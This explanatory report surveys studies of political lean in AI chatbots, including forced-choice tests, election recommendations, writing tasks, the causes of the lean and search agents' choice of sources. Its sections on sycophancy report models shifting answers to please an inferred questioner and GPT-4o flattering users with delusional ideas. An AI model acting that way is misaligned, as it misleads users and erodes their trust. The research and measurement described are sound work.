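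Even this score could be misleading when a question was loaded. One question asked whether the government should decide what colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail", so any defence of academic freedom counted as left-leaning. A second criterion covered the whole answer, including its evidence, framing and conclusion. By that criterion, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers were left of centre, but only 10.5% were solidly left. Of Claude's answers, 81.1% were even-handed and 15.8% were centre-left.

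So the replication overturns the impression that ChatGPT normally withholds conservative arguments, and it confirms that GPT-5.5 leans left, mildly and often. (The likely causes of that lean are a separate question.)

The Post's test deserves more credit than its critics give it. Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers under the same 30-word limit, so the limit doesn't force a model to be one-sided. The test shows what a model includes when it has very little room, and people read very short AI answers, such as the summaries above search results. Not all the questions were fringe ones, either. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty, which The Decoder notes a majority of Americans have supported for decades. Google and OpenAI were also at the same two ends of the ranking in the Polarization Research Lab's survey about an earlier generation of models.

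The test can't support a claim about ordinary conversations, because they rarely have a word limit. Mediaite's headline, "Huge Liberal Bias", leaves out the test conditions.

### A different test, a different ranking

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in the Post's test and worst in one by Vetto, a company that publishes its own AI benchmarks. Vetto's simulated users have varied political views and press the model hard over a conversation. A panel of four models then judges the model, partly on whether it holds its position. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the scenarios at the first attempt, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 57%, GPT-5.5 at 34% and Gemini at 30%. A company's own benchmark is not strong evidence, but the two results are compatible, because a model can lay out both sides fairly in 30 words and still give way when a user keeps pushing. Similarly, Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's paired prompts, while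 the later Grok 4.3 took one side in 73% of its answers in the Post's test.

The most thorough comparison of two tests comes from Switzerland, where citizens vote on national referendums up to four times a year. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models the Smartvote questionnaire, which Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views, and compared the answers with those of 184 members of parliament. Barmettler then had leading models vote yes or no on 48 referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026, using the government's summaries, and compared their votes with the parties' recommendations.

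For eight models with usable results on both the questionnaire and the referendums, Barmettler calculated whether their agreement with the six main parties rose or fell from left to right. The measure is a rank correlation, which is −1 if agreement falls at every step to the right and +1 if it rises at every step. It averaged −0.77 on the questionnaire, the familiar left lean, and +0.34 on the referendums. The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with the Centre party on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums.

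Barmettler favours the explanation that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when asked about a specific bill. Left-wing parties recommend "yes" to change more often, so a model that often says "no" will appear closer to the centre-right even if it holds no centre-right views. Grok 4.20, for example, voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and rejected progressive and conservative ones at nearly the same rate.

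This explanation is uncertain. Smartvote's questions aren't very abstract (one proposes a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month), and the switch from four possible answers to two may account for part of the change. Some models may also have memorised the referendum results. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority of the Swiss public on 97.9% of the referendums. A model that repeated the results would agree most with the parties that usually win, which in Swiss referendums are often the centrist ones. Memorisation could therefore produce the move to the centre, although Barmettler argues that it couldn't. The parliamentary motions that Chen and colleagues used were also concrete, yet the models they tested, which were older, voted most like left-wing and green parties.

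A habit of saying yes or no can look like ideology in other tests too. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, classified the statements in the Political Compass Test and found 36 that lean right and 20 that lean left. A model that tends to agree with whatever it reads would score right of centre, so a tendency to agree can't explain the models' left-wing scores on this test.

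### Who seems to be asking

Survey researchers have known for decades that people adjust their answers to the interviewer. Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether language models do something similar. They asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions from Pew's surveys and checked whether each model's answer was closer to the typical answers of Democrats or Republicans. The answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70–77% of the 500 questions that most divide the parties.

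Then they added one sentence before each question: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share fell to between 14% and 43%, depending on the model. The equivalent sentence from a "progressive Democrat" raised the original share only to 85–93%.

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the effect is lopsided because the models already treat an anonymous questioner as someone who wants a left-leaning answer. When they asked the models to describe the likely questioner, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. On the 30 most partisan questions, they also asked which answer the questioner hoped to hear. The models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time when the questioner gave no identity, 87% when the questioner was a declared progressive, and 19% when the questioner was a declared conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that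 a model's account of its own reasons is unreliable, but these replies do show how the model interprets the prompt when asked about it.

The phrase "as a conservative Republican" may, however, work as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80 across the six), whereas a model with firm views should resist. But the same pattern would appear if every model followed the instruction and gave conservative answers, because those that started furthest left had further to move.

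A smaller check in the same study limits what the theory can explain. Törnberg and Schimmel had the questioner claim to be an ordinary American, a student with civics homework or a retiree filling in a survey. If the left lean were mainly politeness towards professors, the retiree should have received noticeably more conservative answers. The shift was 0.032, compared with 0.47 when the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican. The lean therefore seems to hold for many ordinary questioners, but it is a poor guide to what an openly conservative user will see. A real account's stored memory can reveal far more about a user than one sentence does.

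### Averages that hide extremes

Two models can get the same left-right score even if they answer very differently. In the Post's test of 30 questions, Gemini gave two left-only answers and no right-only ones, while Grok gave 12 left-only and 10 right-only. If each left-only answer counts as −1, each right-only answer as +1 and each two-sided answer as 0, both models average −0.07, although Gemini nearly always presents both sides and Grok usually picks one.

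In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent* (2025), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues found this pattern across issues when they gave 31 models, now mostly superseded, 46 policy questions from a large American election survey. Mistral Nemo's answers were strongly liberal on health care, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on gun control and policing. Testing it only on gun control would therefore have given the opposite result from testing it only on abortion. Most American voters also combine strong views from both sides, so a model like this resembles many moderates.

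Calling the models' views "extreme" requires caution, because the models could only support or oppose each policy and had no way to express a mild opinion. A mixed record could come from strong views that cancel out or from near-indifference. The breakdown by issue is better evidence of strong views than the overall measure of inconsistency, since an indifferent model would be unlikely to give the conservative answer to nearly every question about guns.

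The same study shows how much the results depend on the comparison group. On the main partisan dimension, the models fell between the two parties in Congress, but compared with ordinary voters, most of them looked like committed Democrats. The models also had to pretend to be a member of Congress in one test and a voter in the other, which may have changed their answers.

Averaging across economic and cultural questions can also hide differences between groups of models. Sakhawat and colleagues found that closed models were markedly more culturally progressive than models with downloadable weights. Barmettler found no difference between the two groups on the Swiss questionnaire, whose main left-right scale combines economic and cultural issues.

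### The developer's version and the public's version

Barmettler and Törnberg and Schimmel sent their questions through an API, which lets a program send text to a model and receive its reply. Most people use a website or an app, where the company adds its own system prompt, chooses which version of the model replies and may filter the result. Researchers prefer the API because it is cheap, fast and easier to control.

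In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the website. They switched off memory and, where they could, web search, and submitted each pair of prompts within seconds of each other. Across nine benchmarks, the API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. The systems also ranked differently, with a correlation of only 0.52 between the API and website rankings.

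None of the nine benchmarks measures political leaning, but one measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It pairs a post about a personal quarrel with a version that reverses the moral positions, and counts how often the model sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points better through the API than on the website. If sycophancy partly shapes a model's political answers, those answers could also differ between the API and the website, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

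Adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' system prompts to the API barely reduced the average gap in accuracy between the website and the API, from 6.5 to 6.4 points, counting differences in either direction. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the website and the API were running the same model, so some of the gap may be a difference between models. That would be just as much of a problem for a reader who wants to know how ChatGPT behaves.

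The public version of a model doesn't always behave worse than the API version, so a tester can't correct for the gap by assuming that it does. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), simulated users with conspiratorial or delusional ideas held 20-turn conversations with two ChatGPT models. GPT-4o flattered and encouraged these users nearly twice as much through the API as on the website, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse on the website. When the researchers retested one API model two months later, its behaviour had reversed.

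### What to check before trusting a headline figure

- What is the percentage a percentage of? The Post's 80% is a share of answers to 30 contested questions, while OpenAI's figure of under 0.01% is a share of everything ChatGPT writes.
- Would many people on each side accept the answer that the test assigns to them?
- Could the model write at its normal length, and what did the testers do with refusals? Barmettler had to leave Gemini out of the referendum results because it refused 98% of the short German prompts. Given the full official text, it refused 13%.
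- Did the testers vary the questioner and the language? Mistral's model voted yes on 17% of the Swiss referendums in German and 38% in Italian.
- Are there results for separate issues, and whom does the test treat as the centre?
- Which version did they test, when, and through which interface? Willison, in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, recounts how Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examined a widely shared paper on ChatGPT's political bias and found that it had tested an older model instead.

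## Which way do current systems lean, and why?

Most AI models lean left when a tester makes them take a position, though the lean is much weaker in ordinary writing. The main exception in late 2026 is Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, which heavily favours Republicans in one American test but shows no such preference in some other countries and formats. Experiments show that instructions, post-training and the language of a request can all change a model's lean. Researchers know less about why most mainstream models lean left.

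### Choosing candidates in 479 American races

On 21 October 2026, less than two weeks before the midterm elections, the research and design studio Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress or governor. The studio, led by Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh, used both models through the API with web search switched on and asked about each race three times. Each prompt named the race but not the candidates, so the model had to find them. The prompt also asked for one candidate and told the model not to hedge or list both sides without deciding.

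The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, calculated totals from Convovo's published data. GPT recommended a Democrat or a Republican 1,111 times, and 1,082 of these recommendations (97%) were for Democrats. Grok made 1,038 such recommendations, and 952 (92%) were for Republicans. These percentages exclude refusals, which made up 22% of GPT's answers and 26% of Grok's. Of all 1,437 answers from each model, 75% of GPT's recommended a Democrat and 66% of Grok's recommended a Republican.

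The politics of the district made little difference to the models' picks. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's coverage of the test, reports that GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, while Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. The two models agreed in less than 10% of races. According to Parikh, Grok was more likely to suggest a Democrat when the Republican faced a controversy such as claims of sexual harassment.

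OpenAI objected that Convovo had tested a developer API with a prompt "explicitly demanding a candidate recommendation", and that ChatGPT declines to tell people how to vote. The objection is sound for ordinary use. Both companies' consumer apps refused Convovo's question, and when the Algorithms+Elections Project sent questions through real users' ChatGPT accounts, only 2 of 576 answers about voting contained an outright recommendation. But a model can refuse to recommend a candidate and still favor one. Parikh later used simple workarounds to get recommendations from the consumer apps, and they largely matched the API results. Other companies also build products on the API, and those products may answer questions that ChatGPT refuses.

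Parikh then repeated 30 of the races with web search off and the candidates' names in the prompt. GPT picked the Democrat in 24 races and the Republican in one, and refused in the other five. Grok picked the Democrat in three and refused in the other 27. In a larger run without search, Parikh asked each model about the 479 races three times. Grok refused every time in 441 races, and GPT did so in 43. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is "in the weights", while Grok's depends on what it searches for and finds.

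The claim about GPT is well supported, since its preference persisted without any web pages. The claim about Grok is less certain. As 林 points out, when Convovo removed search, it also added a list of the candidates and their parties to the prompt. Those party labels alone could make a model more cautious. Grok's API also added about 1,240 tokens to every request that Convovo could neither read nor remove, and nobody outside the company knows whether they contained political instructions.

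### Writing about 107 Swedish issues

People ask AI systems for help with writing far more often than they ask which candidate to vote for. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested such writing help before Sweden's parliamentary election in September. The team, led from Chalmers University of Technology, combined each of 107 policy proposals, mostly from Swedish online voter guides, with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech, a policy brief or a social media caption. Each combination had three versions, which asked for text supporting the proposal, text opposing it, or text with no explicit direction. Six models each received all 24,717 prompts, for a total of 148,302 requests.

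Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each text on a five-step scale from "only pro" to "only con". When the prompt did not specify a side, most of GPT's texts were balanced on 77 of the 107 issues. Grok mostly wrote one-sided support on 50 issues, and DeepSeek did so on 38. No model mostly opposed any proposal, which suggests that the wording of the prompts encouraged support. The researchers' example of a neutral prompt is a request for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro".

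Bruinsma and colleagues converted the labels to scores from −2 to +2 and compared them with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The centre-left Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. Grok was almost exactly as close to the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party. Chalmers University of Technology's press release on the study, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), presents these results as evidence of moderation.

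The party comparison can't fully support that headline. A balanced text scores 0, but the voter guides place every party at −2, −1, +1 or +2 on every issue. A model that wrote only balanced texts would therefore be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and nearest to the party with the mildest positions. GPT's distances range from 1.52 to 1.78, as one would expect from such a model. The results are better evidence that no model follows a single party's programme than that the models are centrist.

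Grok's differences on particular issues are more informative. Grok scored +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged −0.03. It also wrote more favourably about deporting dual citizens, banning burqas and niqabs in public, and sending children to prison. Some of this could come from Grok's general tendency to argue for whatever a prompt proposes. But that tendency can't explain why Grok leaned against introducing a third legal gender, scoring −0.46 while the others averaged +0.83.

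The other five models also supported repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, averaging +0.79. They thus tended to write in favour of either extending legal gender recognition or cutting it back, depending on the request. These scores come from Gemini's labels, which the researchers had not yet finished checking against human coders.

### Denmark, Spain and the conservative chatbots

In February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl of the University of Copenhagen and colleagues gave several models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, statements from Danish voter quizzes. All the models were at or left of the centre, close to the Social Democrats and the green party The Alternative, according to the University of Copenhagen news release *Researchers*. This agrees with most earlier questionnaire results.

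The same team then created fictional voters from real candidates' quiz answers and asked the chatbots to recommend a party to each one. The models recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance too often. Some models never recommended the Conservatives, the centre-right Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice. Brandl and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that the models' training text, which is mostly in English, covers some Danish parties better than others. A system with such gaps could give voters poor advice even if it favoured neither left nor right.

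In Spain, researchers at the Open University of Catalonia and the firm Science4Insights tested six AI assistants before the general election of 29 November 2026. They asked 61 questions, such as which party handles immigration best, in Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) reports that 10.2% of the 1,464 answers directly recommended a party. Grok recommended one in 40.6% of its answers, ChatGPT in 14.3%, and Claude and Gemini in less than 1%.

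The Socialists received 23.6% of all recommendations, the left-wing Sumar 16.1%, the conservative People's Party 15.7% and the far-right Vox 10.4%. Judging by its share of the queries, Grok gave about 99 of the 149 answers that chose a party, so these totals mostly reflect its choices. Grok named the Socialists and the People's Party about equally often, at roughly 20% each. ChatGPT chose the Socialists nearly half the time when it chose a party, but it did so in only about 35 answers. In January, before the election was called, it had recommended a party in more than 43% of its answers. A company can therefore make a chatbot state a preference much less often within months, although the researchers could only infer that OpenAI had done so deliberately.

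*Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a study from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, compared mainstream chatbots with two from conservative social networks. The chatbots were given the Political Compass Test and a Pew quiz in autumn 2025, so the models are now at least a generation old. Of the mainstream chatbots that answered, all but Grok still leaned left. Gemini consistently refused to answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused much more often than its predecessor. Grok had moved right on the Political Compass Test since an earlier study, but Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal".

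Arya, the chatbot from the social network Gab, gave conservative answers to almost every question and scored at the far right of Pew's scale. It rated Democrats 20 out of 100 and Republicans 70. Its answers to 42.5% of the questions varied across three attempts. Truth Search, from Donald Trump's network Truth Social, cited conservative outlets but still scored left of centre on both quizzes. Its maker may have changed which sources the chatbot cites without changing the underlying model, which comes from the search company Perplexity.

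### How forced choice and free writing can both be right

A forced choice can turn a slight preference into an almost unanimous result. Suppose a model scores the case for the Democrat at 52 and the case for the opponent at 48 in every race, and always names the candidate with the higher score. It will name Democrats 100% of the time. GPT's 97% therefore measures how consistently the model picks one party, not how strongly it prefers that party. The 479 races also aren't 479 independent measurements, because a preference for one party's position on abortion can affect the choice in nearly all of them.

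This model could write an essay on the same election that gives each candidate almost equal space, and a grader would rightly call it balanced. An essay allows the model to take no side, which Convovo's prompt forbade. But balanced essays don't prove that a model has no preference, since post-training may have taught it to write evenly about politics whatever it would choose when forced to.

The American and Swedish tests differ in more than format. Convovo used a newer version of Grok, let it search the web and asked about people who belong to parties, whereas the Swedish test asked about policies. To isolate the effect of format, a researcher would have to give both tasks to the same model, on the same issues, in the same week.

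Grok's results show the risk of giving a product a permanent political label. Grok favoured Republicans in Convovo's test, but about a year earlier, raters in the survey described in *AI's Political Architecture* had judged a previous version the most left-wing model.

### What experiments show about the causes

A developer or user can change what a model writes by instructing it. When Bruinsma and colleagues asked for texts against a proposal, the six models complied in 97–99% of cases, compared with 83–93% for texts in favour. A one-sided text would not usually be called biased if the user requested it, but a system prompt can give similar instructions without the user seeing them.

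Grok is the best-known example. In July 2025, the Fortune reporter Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) described a new system prompt that told Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased. Users complained that Grok was tilting right again, and in one reply it called electing more Democrats "detrimental". Brookings cites a New York Times test in which Grok's answers moved right on more than half of the questions between its May and July versions.

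Musk also intervened in individual answers. When Grok's answer for the biggest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation and disinformation, Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. In the version released the next day, the answer was low birth rates. Brookings attributes Grok's overall shift mainly to post-training, but the company changed several things in the same period, so comparing versions can't isolate the effect of each change.

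The company's stated aims don't show which way Grok leans. Fox News reports that Musk and X have promoted Grok 4.20 as the least "politically correct" model. Yet a Grok system prompt that Khetan and Khetan reprint doesn't tell the model to give conservative answers. When a user demands a partisan reply, the prompt allows Grok to "pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead. Only testing can show whether a model follows such an instruction.

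**Post-training.** In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of seven small models. They wrote scenarios in which two countries clash, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and varied which countries were involved. For each scenario, they asked which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. A model with a real preference should reverse its answer between the two questions, so they kept only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which most answers reversed.

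The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China, with odds equivalent to choosing it about 46% of the time. The post-trained version's odds were equivalent to about 95%. Both versions share the same pretraining, so something Alibaba did afterwards must have caused the change. In six of the seven model families, post-training moved the model in the direction one would expect from its maker's country, but only Qwen ended up clearly favourable to China.

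The title *It's the Humans, Not the Data* overstates what the experiment showed. Post-training also uses data, and Bladon and Bent didn't test whether the change came from human raters, example answers or something else. They also accept that a base model may have a preference that multiple-choice questions don't reveal. Favouring a country is also different from leaning left or right, although Rozado showed that post-training can change left-right leaning too by training a model to be right-wing.

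Many developers train an assistant to produce answers that a separate model, called a reward model, scores highly. The reward model normally learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) instead trained reward models solely to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets, including science questions and claims checked against Wikipedia, and removed the few items with political content.

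They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. The left-leaning statements received higher average scores in 11 of the 12 combinations of four collections and three model sizes. The gap was usually wider for larger models. A simple model that used only which short word sequences went with true and false statements didn't reproduce the pattern on three of the four collections, so writing style probably doesn't explain most of it.

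The result is real but hard to interpret. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the political statements and may have made the left's positions sound more reasonable. The lean also varied by topic in ways that facts alone don't explain. Adding the topic effects to the baseline in Fulay and colleagues' regression gives a leftward lean more than three times as large on labour unions as on climate change. If the lean came simply from learning facts, it should have been larger on climate change. On the death penalty, the truth-trained models preferred the right-leaning statements.

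Later work has added little about truthfulness itself. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites research by Exler and colleagues (2025) in which larger models agreed more with left-leaning parties. That fits Fulay and colleagues' finding about size, but larger models also differ from smaller ones in ways other than their grasp of facts.

**Language.** *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) gave two American and two Chinese models the same writing tasks in English and Chinese, covering 30 issues concerning the United States and 30 concerning China. On the Chinese issues, the share of DeepSeek-V3's texts that were entirely favourable rose from 10.9% in English to 30.2% in Chinese. For Meta's Llama 3.3, an American model, it rose from 7.0% to 16.7%. Only the language of the prompt changed, so it must have caused the difference, whether through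 the associations of Chinese words or through the text each model had learned from.

The language of a question can also affect how left-wing or right-wing a model's answer is. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were most left-wing and libertarian in English, and often more centrist or right-wing in Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian. But a large change between languages may reflect poor comprehension rather than a different ideology. In Barmettler's Swiss referendum test, Mistral's model voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, which well under 1% of Swiss residents speak.

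### Explanations that researchers have proposed but not proved

The country where a model was made also seems to matter, though the evidence is weaker than for language. Lim and Röttger found that Chinese models wrote more favourably than American ones about China's control over Tibet and its treatment of the Uyghurs. Averaged over all issues, the language of the prompt made slightly more difference than the model's origin, but origin mattered more on many American issues. Buyl, De Bie and colleagues had earlier asked models to describe well-known political figures and found similar divisions by language and region. However, researchers can't assign a model to a country at random, and Chinese and American models also differ in their training text, their makers' policies and the laws they must follow.

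The most common explanation for a left lean is that the training text leans left. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled the text behind three openly documented families of models in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025). They used two other models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The pretraining collections had between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The two post-training collections had 4.5 and 6.3, although only about 2.5% of the post-training documents leaned either way.

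Ceron and colleagues also compared the stance of the documents with the stance of the models in eight policy areas, such as migration and social welfare. The average correlation was 0.88, which they describe as an association, not proof of a cause. A model's answers can't show which documents produced its lean, because the pretraining collections were so similar (an average correlation of 0.96) that a model trained on one would probably match the others too. The source is also hard to trace because post-training collections often include answers written by earlier models, which may pass on a lean that began elsewhere.

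Feng and colleagues (2023) found some experimental support for this idea. When they trained older and much smaller models further on partisan text, the models' politics shifted. Text can therefore cause a lean, but we can't tell from this experiment how much of GPT-6.1 Sol's lean comes from text, because OpenAI doesn't publish the model's training data.

The politics of the people who rate answers could matter too. Fulay and colleagues tested three reward models that others had trained on ordinary human preferences, and all three gave higher scores to left-leaning statements. The raters may have preferred those views, or they may have rewarded politeness and concern for vulnerable people, which the models then associated with left-leaning statements. The lean may also have existed before any rating began. Reward models usually start as pretrained language models, and *Reward Models Inherit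 Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) concludes that they keep some of the earlier model's values. Training one reward model on conservatives' ratings and another on progressives' ratings of the same answers would help separate these explanations.

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* suggests, but does not test, that models also absorb the views of academics and other experts, which often agree with progressive positions. If models defer to experts, they should lean left on climate change but right on rent control, because most economists doubt that rent control makes housing more affordable. Models with a general preference for the left should lean left on both. Testing models on many such pairs of issues could distinguish the two explanations.

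Search may also contribute, particularly in countries where models have learned less about local politics. During Japan's election in February 2026, five models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-wing policy positions. Stanford APARC, a research centre on Asia, reports that the researchers point to the information the models could access as an explanation.

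### Is the lean a defect?

Critics argue that a product used by people of every party shouldn't favour one of them, especially on questions that facts can't settle. Whether the state should execute murderers depends partly on what justice requires, and learning more about deterrence won't answer that. In Convovo's test, one model picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and another picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. Greater accuracy can't justify either record, because the right candidate for a voter also depends on what that voter values.

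Critics also worry that users may mistake a model's political lean for expertise. For example, a user who reads a model's claim that a tax will reduce employment may take it as a summary of the evidence. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* warns that such a claim may partly reflect an assumption the model learned in training.

The opposing view is that some of the apparent lean is accuracy. Human activity has caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century, and Republicans are more likely than Democrats to deny it. If a questionnaire scores the correct answer as left-leaning, an accurate model will land left of centre. A developer who centred the score by making the model doubt climate change would make it less accurate. This argument applies to the factual claim but not to every policy based on it. Someone can accept the science and still oppose a tax on flights,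 one of the proposals in the Swedish study.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) takes the defence much further, arguing that training a model to be honest and harmless necessarily makes it lean left because those aims fit progressive values better than conservative ones. The argument is weakest on what "harmless" means. Someone who believes that abortion kills a person, or that lenient sentencing leaves victims unprotected, also wants to prevent harm. A developer has to decide which harms count and how much, and that decision can favour either side. Grok's different answers on migration, crime and gender are also hard to reconcile with the claim that a left lean is inevitable, unless Grok is less honest or more harmful than the other models.

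## How does an agent's choice of sources tilt its answer?

In Convovo's test of the midterm races, Grok's preference for Republicans seemed to depend on the pages it found. An agent reads only a few of the documents available to it. If those few lean to one side, the answer can mislead even when every citation is correct. This lean can come from the agent's own choices or from which documents publishers let it read.

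### How accurate citations can mislead

Suppose a user asks an agent whether the tariffs have created factory jobs on balance. The agent can find ten relevant documents, five supporting the claim and five opposing it. Its first search returns a report on hiring at steel mills, which supports the claim. The agent puts "steel" in its next query, so the new results contain more about mills that hired and less about car-parts makers that cut jobs. It opens two more supporting documents and one opposing document, then writes its answer. A reader who checked all four links would find no mistake, even though three of the four support the claim and the available documents were evenly split.

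The first document in this example influenced what the agent searched for, which results it opened and when it stopped. (An agent's memory of the user can also change the search.) Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, measured this effect in deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports with citations. They give each document a score from −1 to +1, where the sign shows which side of the claim it supports and the size shows how strongly. They then compare two averages:

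- The **pool target** is the average score of all the documents available for the question.
- The **opened mean** is the average score of the documents that the agent read.

If each supporting document in the tariff example scores +1 and each opposing one −1, the pool target is (5 − 5)/10 = 0 and the opened mean is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. The available documents are evenly split, but three of the four the agent opened support the tariffs.

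The pool target describes the balance of the documents, not the truth about tariffs. If four of the five supporting documents repeat one lobby group's estimate, an even split overstates the support. Xiao and colleagues count every document equally in their tests, though their method also allows weights for quality or duplication. Someone still has to choose which documents go in the pool, and on a contested question that choice can favour one side.

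### Correcting for what the agent chose to read

Xiao and colleagues also built a method that estimates the pool target from a single search. It requires a log of the probability that the agent would open each document at each step. The method gives more weight to documents the agent was unlikely to open, much as a pollster who reached too few students gives more weight to each student's answer.

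Suppose the agent had a 15% chance of opening each supporting document and a 5% chance of opening each opposing one at every step. It was three times as likely to open each supporting document, so each opposing document gets three times the weight. The one opposing document then balances the three supporting documents, and the corrected estimate is 0.

The full method also gives extra weight to documents from late in a search, because many searches stop before then. It then uses a statistical model to predict the score of every document in the pool, including those the agent never opened. When the agent has read only a few documents, one unlikely choice can change the weighted result a lot, so the method pulls the estimate towards the model's predictions.

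In the main test, two models with downloadable weights searched 3,169 medical studies to answer 200 questions from systematic reviews. The researchers kept the studies the same but listed either the supporting or the opposing ones first. Reversing the order moved the opened mean by an average of 0.24 on the scale from −1 to +1. The correction reduced this shift to 0.15. It also slightly reduced the estimate's average error relative to the pool target, from 0.174 to 0.158.

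The gains were much larger with Open Deep Research, a publicly available agent, on 36 general debate questions, but most of the improvement came from the statistical prediction. After the agent had opened two documents, their mean was 0.57 away from the pool target on average, and the corrected estimate was 0.23 away. The statistical prediction alone, which used nothing the agent had read, had an average error of 0.24.

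The study is therefore better evidence of the problem than of a cure. Its most direct evidence comes from pairs of searches that began with the same query but received the documents in opposite orders. By the fourth round, the two searches had different queries in 64% of the pairs.

In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues separated the effect of the agent's choice of documents from the effect of its decision to stop. They replaced the agent's choices with random ones, its stopping decision with a fixed ten rounds, or both. The effect of document choice was fairly consistent when they repeated a question (an intraclass correlation of about 0.68, where 1 would mean identical effects each time), while the effect of stopping was mostly noise (about 0.10).

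None of these data came from partisan news. Political searches could be more lopsided than medical ones, because opposing sides often use different words. A search for "death tax" finds different writers from a search for "estate tax", though both are the same tax. It is also harder to score which side a news article favors than to score the result of a drug trial. A researcher who tests ChatGPT from outside doesn't have the log of probabilities or a list of the documents it could have opened, so the correction is mainly useful to developers.

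### Preferences for particular publishers

A model may prefer one of two equivalent articles because of the publisher's name. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from six developers for this preference. The researchers showed each model pairs of news stories with the same meaning, attributed to different outlets, and asked which story met higher journalistic standards. They repeated this for every pairing in a set of 20 left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and controlled for the order of the stories. A model with no preference between outlets would choose each one about half the time.

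Larger models, such as GPT-4.1 Mini and Microsoft's Phi-4, had strong preferences among news outlets, while the smallest models had almost none. The models with strong preferences mostly agreed, ranking left-leaning and centrist outlets above right-leaning ones. A model's stated outlet preferences often predicted its choices between stories poorly.

The researchers then used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides. For each event, a model had to choose between three articles, one each from the left, centre and right. The researchers hid the outlets' names in one version, showed them in another, and swapped them in others, so that a right-leaning article might appear under a left-leaning outlet's name.

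Showing source names moved most models' choices towards the left and centre. When the names were swapped, right-leaning articles were chosen more often under left-leaning or centrist names than under their own. The names thus increased an existing tilt against right-leaning articles, so a test that attributes every choice against them to the articles' politics would get the cause wrong.

Telling the models not to favour any source barely helped, and sometimes it increased their preference for the left and centre. Models can follow more specific instructions, however. In a shopping test, telling GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price raised how often it chose the cheapest seller from 48% to 70%. An operator who wants balanced sources might therefore do better with "open at least one article from each side" than with "don't be biased", though the shopping result doesn't prove this would work for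 news.

These preferences aren't obviously a fault. Librarians also trust some newspapers more than others, and an outlet's past accuracy is useful when a reader can't check a claim. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preferences are desirable. Some of the models' judgements were odd, such as preferring news sources with fewer followers, but popularity is a weak sign of accuracy. Comparing how the models treat left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with equal records of accuracy would show whether they respond to reliability or to politics.

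The cause is also unknown. The researchers counted how often each outlet's name appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. Fox News appeared often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often and ranked high. This rules out only the simplest explanation, that outlets rank higher when they appear more often with the phrase, because the counts don't distinguish praise from criticism.

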